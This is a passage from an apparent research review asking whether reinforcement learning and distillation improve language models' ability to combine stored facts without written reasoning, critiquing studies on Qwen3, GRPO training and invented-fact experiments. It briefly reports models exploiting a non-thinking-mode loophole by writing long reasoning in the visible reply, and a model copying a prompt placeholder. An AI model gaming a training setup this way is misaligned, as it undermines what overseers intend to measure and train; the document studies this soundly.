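All the models failed more often on deeper questions. Qwen2.5 failed on 69.8% of the questions at depth 4, 78.9% at depth 6 and 81.1% at depth 8. Qwen3-8B failed on 56.8% at depth 4, but by depth 8 it no longer did better than Qwen2.5. Yu and colleagues report that it failed all 11 of its depth-8 questions, although their breakdown by task implies that it got one right.

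The task also changes between depth 2 and depth 4, so the rise isn't due to depth alone. In the deeper questions, the model must put all the events in order, pick one that came after a given event, or pick one that fell between two others. At depth 4, Qwen3-8B failed on 92.9% of the ordering questions but 38.5% of those that asked for a later event. The depth figures are approximate, because questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts count towards depths 4, 6 and 8.

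Some of these failures may be right answers, because two example questions from Yu and colleagues have more than one correct option. One asks which event happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and its options include the Black Death and the printing press, which both came later. Another asks for an event between the end of World War I and the moon landing, and its options include the discovery of penicillin (1928) and the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962), which both fit.

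The same problem appears in the list of typical failures from the science and history test. One model answered that Yuri Gagarin's flight took place between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing, which is true, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. If many questions have this problem, even a model that combines the facts perfectly would have a high failure rate.

### How the Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B

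Yu and colleagues call Qwen3-8B a native RLVR model and contrast it with a model that merely imitates reasoning traces. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B mainly by distillation.

The largest Qwen3 models went through reinforcement learning on reasoning. The Qwen team first fine-tuned them on long written solutions, then ran GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Further fine-tuning added the non-thinking mode, and a last round of reinforcement learning covered more general tasks.

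For the smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, the team replaced these four stages with two phases of distillation. They first trained the small model on responses that larger models had written, with and without thinking. Then the small model wrote its own responses, and the team trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger Qwen3 model. The larger models' reinforcement learning therefore affected Qwen3-8B only indirectly.

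In a separate experiment, the team did try reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint after the first phase of distillation. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%. Starting from the same checkpoint, the second phase of distillation raised the score to 74.4% and used about a tenth as much computing time.

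Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes are therefore both distilled models, so comparing them can't show that reinforcement learning beats distillation. They also have different base models, and Qwen3-8B's training covered the non-thinking mode in which Yu and colleagues tested it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in base models and point to two other distilled models, one built on Qwen2.5 and one on Llama 3, as a partial control. But they report only fact stability for these two (40.5% and 76.9%), which doesn't measure how well either model combines the facts it knows.

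### All the main tests allowed some reasoning

Yu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking block, but the standard prompt still required a short reasoning section in the visible reply before the answer, and allowed 512 tokens in total. A model could write that the telephone dates from 1876 and powered flight from 1903 before answering which came first.

They removed the reasoning section in only one experiment, with one model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 122 questions whose component facts it knew:

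| | Right | Declined to answer | Right among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then answer | 26.2% | 3.3% | 27% |
| Answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 26% |

The advantage of written reasoning is 6.5 points, but almost all of it comes from the model declining more often when it couldn't reason first. When it did answer, it was right about equally often either way. It may have declined the harder questions, in which case this comparison leaves out some of the benefit of reasoning. The two prompts produced the same answer to only 32% of the questions, so many answers changed even though the totals were similar.

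Yu and colleagues don't report this test for Qwen3-8B, DeepHermes or any of the models they trained themselves, so their results can't show which kind of post-training produces better direct answers.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B's hidden representations at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. They took the representation from a question that the model answered correctly and inserted it at the same point in a question that it got wrong. If the representation contained the first question's answer, the model might then give that answer to the second question. It never did in 160 attempts across ten layers. But the model was about to write a reasoning section, so it did not need to have the answer yet. The result is therefore only weak evidence of what it could do if it had to answer at once.

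Comparisons of dates, like the sums in Greenblatt's test, let a model look up all the facts in parallel. A depth-8 question therefore needs eight parallel lookups and then a comparison, rather than the eight sequential lookups of an eight-hop question. So a training method could make a model much better at comparing dates without improving its answers to two-hop questions.

### Training one model in three ways

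The study's most informative comparison starts from a single model, which removes differences between base models. Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on final answers alone, on reasoning traces followed by answers, or with GRPO. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows residual composition failure.

| Training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
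|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Answers, depths 2 and 4 | 19.0% | 63.8% | – | – |
| Traces, depths 2 and 4 | 23.5% | 76.9% | – | – |
| GRPO, depths 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| GRPO, depths 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO, depths 2, 4 and 6, heavier | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| GRPO, all four depths, heavier | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

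The heavier runs went through the data eight times instead of four and trained more added weights. GRPO cut failure at depth 4 by 45 to 62 points, while fact stability barely changed. The gains were much smaller at depths left out of training. The model trained only on depths 2 and 4 improved by about 19 points at depth 6 and 7 points at depth 8. Performance at depth 8 improved greatly only when the training included depth-8 questions.

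A second table from Yu and colleagues implies a gain of 36 points at depth 4, rather than the 46 in the table above. It reports failure rates of 66.7% for the untrained model and 30.8% for the first of the two models trained on depths 2, 4 and 6.

A bigger worry is that GRPO training may have used the test questions. The benchmark has 30 questions with two facts and 90 each with four, six and eight. Depths 2 and 4 contain 120 questions, depths 2 to 6 contain 210, and all four contain 300. Yu and colleagues report exactly these numbers of training questions and describe no separate training set. A model that had learned the answers to particular questions would show the same pattern as the table, with large gains at the depths it trained on and small gains elsewhere. Where a question has two right answers, the model could also have learned which one the answer key lists.

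Memorisation may not explain all of the improvement. The copy trained on final answers was apparently given the same 120 questions, yet its failure rate at depth 4 fell by only 6 points. This may be because it went through them just four times, or because it was asked for reasoning in the test but had been trained without it. Training on depths 2 and 4 also improved results at depth 6, and that gain can't come from memorising depth-6 questions. But all the depths use the same 79 facts, so the model may have become quicker to recall the right dates, or it may have become better at giving answers in a form the judge would accept. The untrained model's figure at depth 6 also comes from only 38 questions.

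The model wrote out its reasoning during GRPO training. The reward was 1 for a matching final answer, plus 0.1 for each of two formatting tags, minus 0.2 if the model copied the prompt's template into its reasoning. As in any GRPO run, the update covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The result is therefore better short written reasoning, and Yu and colleagues didn't check whether direct answers improved too.

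They also conclude that training on traces can damage composition, because failure at depth 4 rose from 69.8% to 76.9%. The untrained baseline had only 53 questions, so a rise of 7 points is well within the range of chance. They don't say who wrote the traces or how long the traces were, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to trace distillation in general. The comparison with GRPO shows a much larger gap at depth 4, 52 points, but it is open to the same doubt about the test questions.

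Repeating the GRPO training on other models adds little support. The trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed on 17.9% of the questions at depth 4 and 42.9% at depth 6, but without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of this came from the training. The trained Mistral-7B base model made no errors at depths 4, 6 and 8, even though its training left out depth 8. Yu and colleagues suspect that the filters selected unusually easy questions for it, which seems more plausible than the model learning near-perfect composition in about an hour of training.

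### Longer written reasoning

Yu and colleagues also let Qwen3-8B think for up to 16,000 tokens before it answered. Its failure rate fell from 56.8% to 28.6% at depth 4, and from 92.3% to 23.1% at depth 8. They conclude that chain of thought reduces failures threefold to fivefold, but the reduction at depth 4 is only twofold.

The reduction in failure was smaller still for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it was told to think step by step and allowed twice as many tokens. Its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 39.3% at depth 4 and from 78.9% to 68.8% at depth 6, and didn't change at depth 2. In both experiments the model already wrote some reasoning in the standard test, so the figures measure the benefit of writing more reasoning rather than the advantage of written reasoning over a direct answer.

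The benefit also depended heavily on the task. With long thinking, Qwen3-8B failed on only 4.0% of the questions that asked it to put events in order, which have a single right answer, but on 53.1% of the questions that asked for a later event. The Magna Carta example is one of these later-event questions, so many of the remaining failures may come from questions with two right answers, which more reasoning would not fix.

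### Direct answers when the model knows every fact

Yu and colleagues argue that models have trouble assembling facts rather than retrieving them. They base this partly on an experiment that gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented facts in the prompt. They report that the model failed on 88.9% of the questions whose sub-questions it answered correctly.

The figures behind that rate contradict each other. The model scored 97% on a set of 33 questions about which invented place lies east of another, so it can have made only one mistake. But for the same set, the paper reports 11 failures among the 12 questions that passed the filter.

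Newer results point the other way. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of facts from Wikidata. One two-hop question asks in what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. They also kept a chain for a given model only if that model could answer every single-fact question in it.

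DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. On questions with four or more hops, they got at most 12% right. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. These models can combine two or three facts without writing out the steps, but they have much more trouble when the facts must come from memory.

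That test is much closer to latent composition than the questions about dates, but Detkov and colleagues don't compare versions of the same base model with different post-training. The clearest comparison would be to ask one model the same two-hop questions after each stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suitable series of stages for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RLVR.

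The prompt would have to prevent written reasoning at every stage. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), which introduced the SOCRATES dataset, did this by telling instruction-tuned models to fill in a blank.

Comparing a hybrid model's answers with thinking on and off is easier, but it only shows how much the trained model gains from thinking. It can't show how training changed the model's direct answers, because both modes use the same weights. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) tested Qwen3 models in both modes. The models did about equally well on the separate sub-questions, but thinking significantly improved their answers to the full questions.

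*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares direct answers before and after reasoning training from the same starting model, using a test of Greek language understanding with no reasoning requested. A Qwen model scored 0.680 before the training and 0.683 after it, and a version also trained on direct answers scored 0.696. Both differences were within the normal variation between training runs. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, reasoning training alone lowered the score by 1.6 points. On this evidence, reasoning training changed direct answers little. But a general language test may contain few questions that require combining stored facts, so a change in latent composition could go unnoticed.

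## Reinforcement learning on answers given without thinking

Ordinary RLVR can improve direct answers only as a side effect. Some researchers have instead run reinforcement learning on answers given without a thinking phase. This can mean that the model must reply with only the answer, which makes it a no-CoT answer, or that it only has to skip its marked thinking block and can still write out its working at any length in the visible reply. An improvement in the second setting is weak evidence about latent composition.

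### Rewarding direct answers to one-hop questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded strictly direct answers. They prompted the model to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible, sampled five answers to each question, and used GRPO to reward the correct ones. All the questions were one-hop and came without supporting documents, so the model had to recall one stored fact each time.

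They trained three instruction-tuned models on each of four question sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (many about obscure people and things) and SimpleQA (very hard questions).

To measure recall rather than facts learned during training, the researchers removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. For each test question, they selected up to ten training questions with a similar meaning, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. This cut the Natural Questions test set from 3,610 to 3,300 questions. The filter keeps test questions that only share an answer with a training question, so a model could still gain a little by learning which answers are common.

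The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Across the four datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 27% of its starting value. Scores hardly changed on SimpleQA, and the average gain on the other three was about 36%. Larger models gained just as much. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. The models also improved when Yang and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, again with the exception of SimpleQA.

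Supervised methods did worse than reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 23.7% after fine-tuning on the correct answers, 22.9% after training on pairs of a correct answer and a common wrong one, and 27.0% after repeatedly sampling its own answers and training on the correct ones. It reached 34.1% with reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own answers but makes the wrong ones less likely as well as making the correct ones more likely.

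PopQA is an exception that Yang and colleagues don't discuss. Fine-tuning on correct answers took Qwen2.5-7B to 22.1% on PopQA, almost the same as reinforcement learning, and gave the other two models about three-quarters of the gain they got from reinforcement learning. PopQA's questions come from a small number of templates, so a model may improve a lot just by learning what kind of answer each template calls for.

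They also tried to get the same gains without any training. Taking the most common of 32 direct answers barely helped. Asking the untrained models to think step by step helped only in some cases, and they always scored well below the trained models answering directly. Only the untrained models used written reasoning in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much written reasoning would still add after training.

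### Better recall or clearer answers

Some of the improvement may have come from the wording of the answers. Qwen2.5-72B decided which answers earned a reward and also marked the test. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 of its decisions from before the training and 100 from after. It never accepted a wrong answer, but it did reject correct ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
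| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 |
| Correct according to Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 59 |

Yang and colleagues use this check to argue that the models did not learn to fool the judge, which seems right. But the judge's count rises by 14 and the human count by only 8, because the judge recognised a larger share of the correct answers after training. The samples are small, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. If the same rates applied to Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, its real accuracy would have risen from about 27% to 37%, a gain of 10 points instead of 13.

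### Facts the model already had

The test facts weren't in the training questions, so the models must have had most of them already. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, much of the gap closed. The untrained models could therefore produce most of these answers too, but only rarely.

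They also looked at questions where a model's most likely answer was wrong before training. If the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples taken before training, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. This rose to about 84% if the correct answer had appeared in 65 or more samples. If it had never appeared, the trained model still got 6% to 13% of the questions right.

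They conclude that reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to retrieve and adds few or no new ones. The evidence fits that conclusion, although pass@k can overstate how many facts a model has stored, because in 256 attempts a model can guess a year or a country by luck.

The most useful training questions were the ones the model seemed unable to answer. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equally large set of easy questions. This is partly because GRPO gives a correct answer more credit when correct answers are rarer. If one of five answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +2, but if four are correct, each gets only +0.5. Each question also came up eight times in training, so the model had 40 chances to answer it correctly.

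Reinforcement learning fails when correct answers are too rare, which is how Yang and colleagues explain the SimpleQA results. Similarly, when they rewarded only answers that matched the reference word for word, the gains on Natural Questions shrank to between 1 and 4 points.

Frontier models also store many facts that they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33%. If training like that of Yang and colleagues also works on models of this size,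 there are many stored facts it could help them recall.

### What this predicts for two-hop questions

Suppose a model recalls each fact 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then recalls both facts in a pair 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If training raises recall of single facts to 75%, the model recalls both facts 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, so a 15-point gain on single facts produces a 20-point gain on pairs.

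The model still has to combine the two facts. If it does so half the time when it can recall both, its accuracy on direct two-hop answers rises from 18% to 28%. The compositionality gap stays at 50%, because the model can now recall both facts for more questions but still combines them in only half of those cases. So reinforcement learning on single facts could noticeably improve direct answers to two-hop questions without improving latent composition.

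The two lookups aren't independent, because a question about a famous singer, for example, will often involve two facts that are both easy to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models store popular and obscure facts almost equally well, but that recall of the popular ones is often more than 25 points better. Suppose the model recalls the facts in half of all questions 90% of the time, and the facts in the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but both lookups succeed in 45% of cases, instead of the 36% expected if they were independent. If training raises the two rates to 95% and 55%, the average is again 75% and both lookups succeed in 60% of cases. The gain on pairs is then 15 points, the same as the gain on single facts.

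A bigger problem is that the second lookup depends on the first, so the bridge entity has to be ready earlier than the answer to a one-hop question, which is only needed by the last layer. The reward in Yang and colleagues' training depended only on the final output, so the training could have worked by ranking the correct answer first in the last few layers, which would be too late to help with a second hop. It could also have strengthened the lookup itself in the middle layers, in which case two-hop answers should improve.

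Yang and colleagues did not test composition, so we can't tell from their results which of these possibilities is right. A simple follow-up could train a model on single facts and then test whether it can directly answer two-hop questions that combine them. Rewarding direct two-hop answers instead could reward shortcuts, and it might also have the same problem as SimpleQA. If a model gets such questions right 4% of the time, all five of its answers to a question will be wrong about 82% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that question under GRPO.

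### Written reasoning also helps with single facts

Written reasoning helps models answer one-hop questions as well as two-hop ones, so letting the model take one step at a time may not be the only reason it helps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on mostly one-hop questions, with thinking on and off. All three models did better with thinking on.

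They found two reasons for this. The first is the extra computation that additional tokens allow, as with the filler in Greenblatt's test. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% with the repeated sentence. On a set of simpler questions about entities, it was 45.7% and 55.4%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching on the thinking mode. Real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a related calculation, so the meaningless text seems to provide most of the benefit when the model has one attempt. Over many attempts, real reasoning did better than the repeated sentence.

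The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues took the recalled facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. The model then answered correctly with thinking off. Filler of a similar length did not help.

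Recalling facts this way can also mislead the model. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, made three open reasoning models answer with an empty thinking block. Accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA fell by 6.9 points on average. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, while a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a point.

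Written reasoning therefore helps on two-hop questions partly by improving recall. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly with or without written reasoning, but recalls single facts 75% of the time with it and 60% without. If the lookups are independent, its two-hop accuracy would still be about 20 points higher with reasoning. To isolate composition, researchers need to check that the model can answer both the component questions and the combined question without written reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues also found no sign that thinking helped more on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on simple ones, though they had too few multi-step and reasoning questions to rule it out.

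Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, this time letting it write out its reasoning. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset it had not trained on, its score rose from 25.5% to 27.6%. The share of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference rose much more, from 7.5% to 17.0%, but this must mostly reflect a change in the form of the answers. On questions it got right only after training, the model often named the answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more carefully.

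That pattern suggests that training with written reasoning can also make facts easier to recall, which might improve direct answers too. But Ma and Hewitt ran these tests with reasoning enabled, so this remains a guess.

### Non-thinking mode still allows long reasoning

Ma and Hewitt also used the empty thinking block on MATH, a set of competition problems. The small distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 65.5% with the empty block and 64.9% with its normal reasoning. Such a small model is very unlikely to be able to solve two-thirds of these problems without written reasoning, so it presumably wrote out the solutions in its visible replies. With the empty block, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 80.9% to 25.9%, so the block's effect evidently varies widely between models.

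Reinforcement learning can exploit this loophole. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems in non-thinking mode, in which Qwen3's template places an empty thinking block before the reply. They then tested the models in the same mode on 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%.

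Its average reply also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", which are typical of Qwen3's thinking mode, rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage. They argue that the model mostly learned to reason in the visible reply as it already could in its thinking block, and they tested this in two main ways.

The first test exaggerates what the model learned. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change that training made to them, the scaled model has the weights

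$$W_0 + c\,\Delta W$$

Setting c = 1 gives the trained model, and c = 3 makes the change three times as large. Accuracy rose to 72% at c = 3, just below the original model's 74% with thinking on, and then fell to 42% at c = 5. Replies at c = 3 averaged 19,200 tokens. If training had taught the model a new way of solving problems, a larger change might have raised its accuracy above 74%.

About half of those replies also contained the tag that closes a thinking block, usually near the end, where the model puts it in thinking mode. The template had already closed the empty block and the reward didn't depend on the tag, so this is strong evidence that the training had pushed the model towards its thinking mode. The 72% is slightly inflated, because Zhu and colleagues looked for the best value of c on the same 90 problems.

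In the second test, they swapped part of the activations between the original and the trained model. At each layer, they identified the eight directions that best separate the original model's activations in thinking mode from those in non-thinking mode. While the trained model generated a reply, they ran the original model on the same tokens and replaced the trained model's values along those directions with the original model's. They also did the reverse.

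| | Accuracy | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.9% | 2,700 |
| Trained model | 41.1% | 7,000 |
| Trained model with the original's values | 24.4% | 4,200 |
| Original model with the trained model's values | 30.0% | 4,500 |

The exchange removed 75% of the trained model's gain, and the reverse exchange gave the original model 50% of it. Replacing the eight directions along which the activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, and replacing eight random directions removed none. The percentages are approximate because each condition had only two replies per problem, but the difference in results between the sets of directions is large enough to support the explanation.

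Zhu and colleagues also suggest why this happens even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Correct replies tend to look slightly more like thinking-mode text than wrong replies to the same question, so GRPO reinforces that style. A single training step they computed moved the model's activations towards thinking mode, and this movement disappeared when they shuffled the advantages among the replies.

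None of this is an improvement in no-CoT answers, because the model was already writing out a chain of thought before the training, which then more than doubled its length. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, so nearly all of a 2,700-token reply is working. In both tests, accuracy largely rose and fell with the length of the replies, until they became too long to finish. To measure direct answers, Zhu and colleagues would have had to make the model begin its reply with the number.

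The same caution applies to any comparison of a hybrid model with thinking on and off. Unless the prompt or the scoring rules out visible steps, the comparison may be between long and short written reasoning. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the instruction to give a single entity serves this purpose. Their reward did not penalise longer replies, however, so answer length is worth checking when repeating this kind of training.

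### The same tasks with and without reasoning

A third experiment compares reinforcement learning on direct answers with reinforcement learning on written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026; not the *Composition Collapse* team) used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. For each task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in two separate runs. In one, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before the answer. In the other, the prompt forbade reasoning and the reply had to start with the answer, so these were true no-CoT answers.

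To find out whether the written reasoning mattered, they interrupted it at different points and checked how likely the model was to give its eventual answer at once. If $p_k$ is that probability after the first k tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ is the probability after all T of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is 90% sure of its answer after the first token and stays that way, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms). They also measured sufficiency, which is how often another model reads the same answer from the reasoning with or without seeing the question.

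On tasks where both measures were below 0.15 at the end of training, the two kinds of training worked about equally well, with the model trained on direct answers ahead by 5 points on average. On the remaining tasks, training with reasoning gave 18 points higher accuracy. Reasoning mattered in geometry problems, for example, where the model worked out the equations of lines and then where they met. It mattered little when the model had to transform a grid of numbers, and there the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan.

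Tasks with low CIR are some of the best evidence that ordinary RLVR can improve direct answers. On these tasks, the model's answer hardly changes when its reasoning is cut off almost immediately. If accuracy rose during training, the model got better at answering with almost no written reasoning, even though it was always prompted to reason. In an extreme case, by the end of training on one logic puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B was copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the prompt and then giving its answer.

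But direct answers seem to improve here because the model has stopped using its reasoning. Once the written reasoning no longer affects the answer, rewarding reasoning and answer together is much the same as rewarding a direct answer. That can only happen if the model earns rewards often enough without reasoning. Two-hop questions about stored facts are different, because models usually do far better when they write down the bridge entity. GRPO would then reinforce replies that name the bridge, and the model would be under little pressure to find it without writing it down.

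The low-CIR tasks may also need reasoning more than the comparison suggests. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the model on written solutions to eight of these tasks from OpenAI's o3-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Without this step, reinforcement learning levelled off at about 30% accuracy. With the larger sets of solutions, it reached roughly 50% to 63%, and CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Reasoning had originally been no better than a direct answer largely because the 3-billion-parameter model reasoned badly on those tasks.

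ReasoningGym tasks also supply all the necessary information in the prompt, so none of them requires recalling one obscure fact to look up another. A network can do many of them, such as counting the ones in a binary number, at least partly in parallel.

On harder problems, training made the model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the model on the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. Much of the accuracy gain would probably disappear if the model had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

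## Fine-tuning on written steps and direct answers about invented facts

Reinforcement learning rewards steps that a model wrote itself. Fine-tuning a model on steps that researchers wrote is closer to trace distillation. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models this way on two-hop questions about invented people, then tested them on similar questions that required direct answers. Llama 3 8B got none of them right, even though it could state every fact and was usually right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

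Russ, one of the invented people, is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have memorised where Russ's spouse was born, and it can't guess the city from anything else about Russ. Balesni and colleagues also wrote all the training text about these people, so they could make sure a test person and the right city never appeared in the same document. A model that still names the right city more often than chance must have identified it through the spouse.

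### The training data and the result

They invented 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and a birth city, and used them in two ways:

| | Single facts | Two-hop questions with steps | Two-hop questions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 triplets | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 triplets | Training | Test | Test |

The 450 triplets show the model how to combine two facts, with and without written steps. If it learns a general procedure from them, it should be able to apply that procedure to the other 243 triplets, whose facts it also knows.

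Each question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question–answer pairs. Of these, 13,500 contain a written step and another 13,500 give the answer to a two-hop question directly. The written step is one sentence, such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing."

In the direct test, the prompt told the model to write only the answer and gave 20 solved examples. For the open models, Balesni and colleagues also blocked every token that wasn't part of a possible answer, so these models couldn't write out any reasoning.

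The four fine-tuned models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the step. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on these written-out answers, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When the models had to answer directly, all four were at chance, and the compositionality gap was close to 100%.

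Accuracy could hide some partial success, because a model might move the right city up its ranking without putting it first. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the test loss, which is −ln p for an answer to which the model gives probability p. If a model considers 243 cities equally likely, its loss on the right one is ln 243 ≈ 5.5. If it raises the right city's probability to 1 in 50, the loss falls to 3.9, even though it may still choose another city. They compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two were nearly identical throughout training, so there was no sign of even partial composition. (They couldn't compute this for the OpenAI models.)

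### What the written steps contributed

An appendix to Balesni and colleagues' paper gives the most direct evidence on whether training on written steps improves answers given without them. They retrained Llama 3 8B twice, once without the examples that contain written steps and once on single facts alone. All three versions of the model recalled the single facts about equally well. The two versions trained without step examples did much worse on two-hop questions when asked to reason step by step, but direct answers stayed at chance in all three.

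Training on written steps made answers with written reasoning much more accurate but had no effect on direct answers, so the gap between the two widened. Training on the 13,500 examples of direct answers didn't help the model answer directly about new people either. It seems to have fit those examples by memorising a city for each of the 450 people.

A weakness of this comparison is that direct accuracy started at zero. If some other obstacle stops the model from combining these particular facts, written steps could still help where that obstacle is absent, and the experiment would not show it. One-sentence steps also differ greatly from the traces developers use for distillation, which can run to thousands of tokens and include planning and checking. None of the versions used reinforcement learning. In a separate test of 19 models on real facts, Balesni and colleagues excluded reasoning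 models because it isn't always possible to stop them from reasoning first.

### Storing the facts in the right layers

They then tried two ways of removing possible obstacles inside Llama 3 8B. The first was meant to ensure that the model could look up the spouse before looking up the birth city. They trained the model on facts about spouses, updating only layers 0 to 12, and then on facts about birth cities, updating only layers 12 to 24. Finally, they trained all layers on two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned in the earlier stages.

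Direct answers still failed. The test loss fell slightly but remained close to that of a random answer. A control run with the same stages but all layers trainable throughout also failed.

Storing the facts in the right order is evidently not enough, though the test has some flaws. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling single facts, so it sometimes lacked one of the two facts it needed. The third stage could also change any layer, so the facts may not have stayed where the first two stages put them. The right order also would not solve the other suspected problem, which is how the network represents the bridge.

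### Training the network to represent the bridge

The second remedy rewarded the network for working out the bridge entity. To the usual training loss, which depends only on the output, Balesni and colleagues added a term that depends on the hidden representation after layer 10, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

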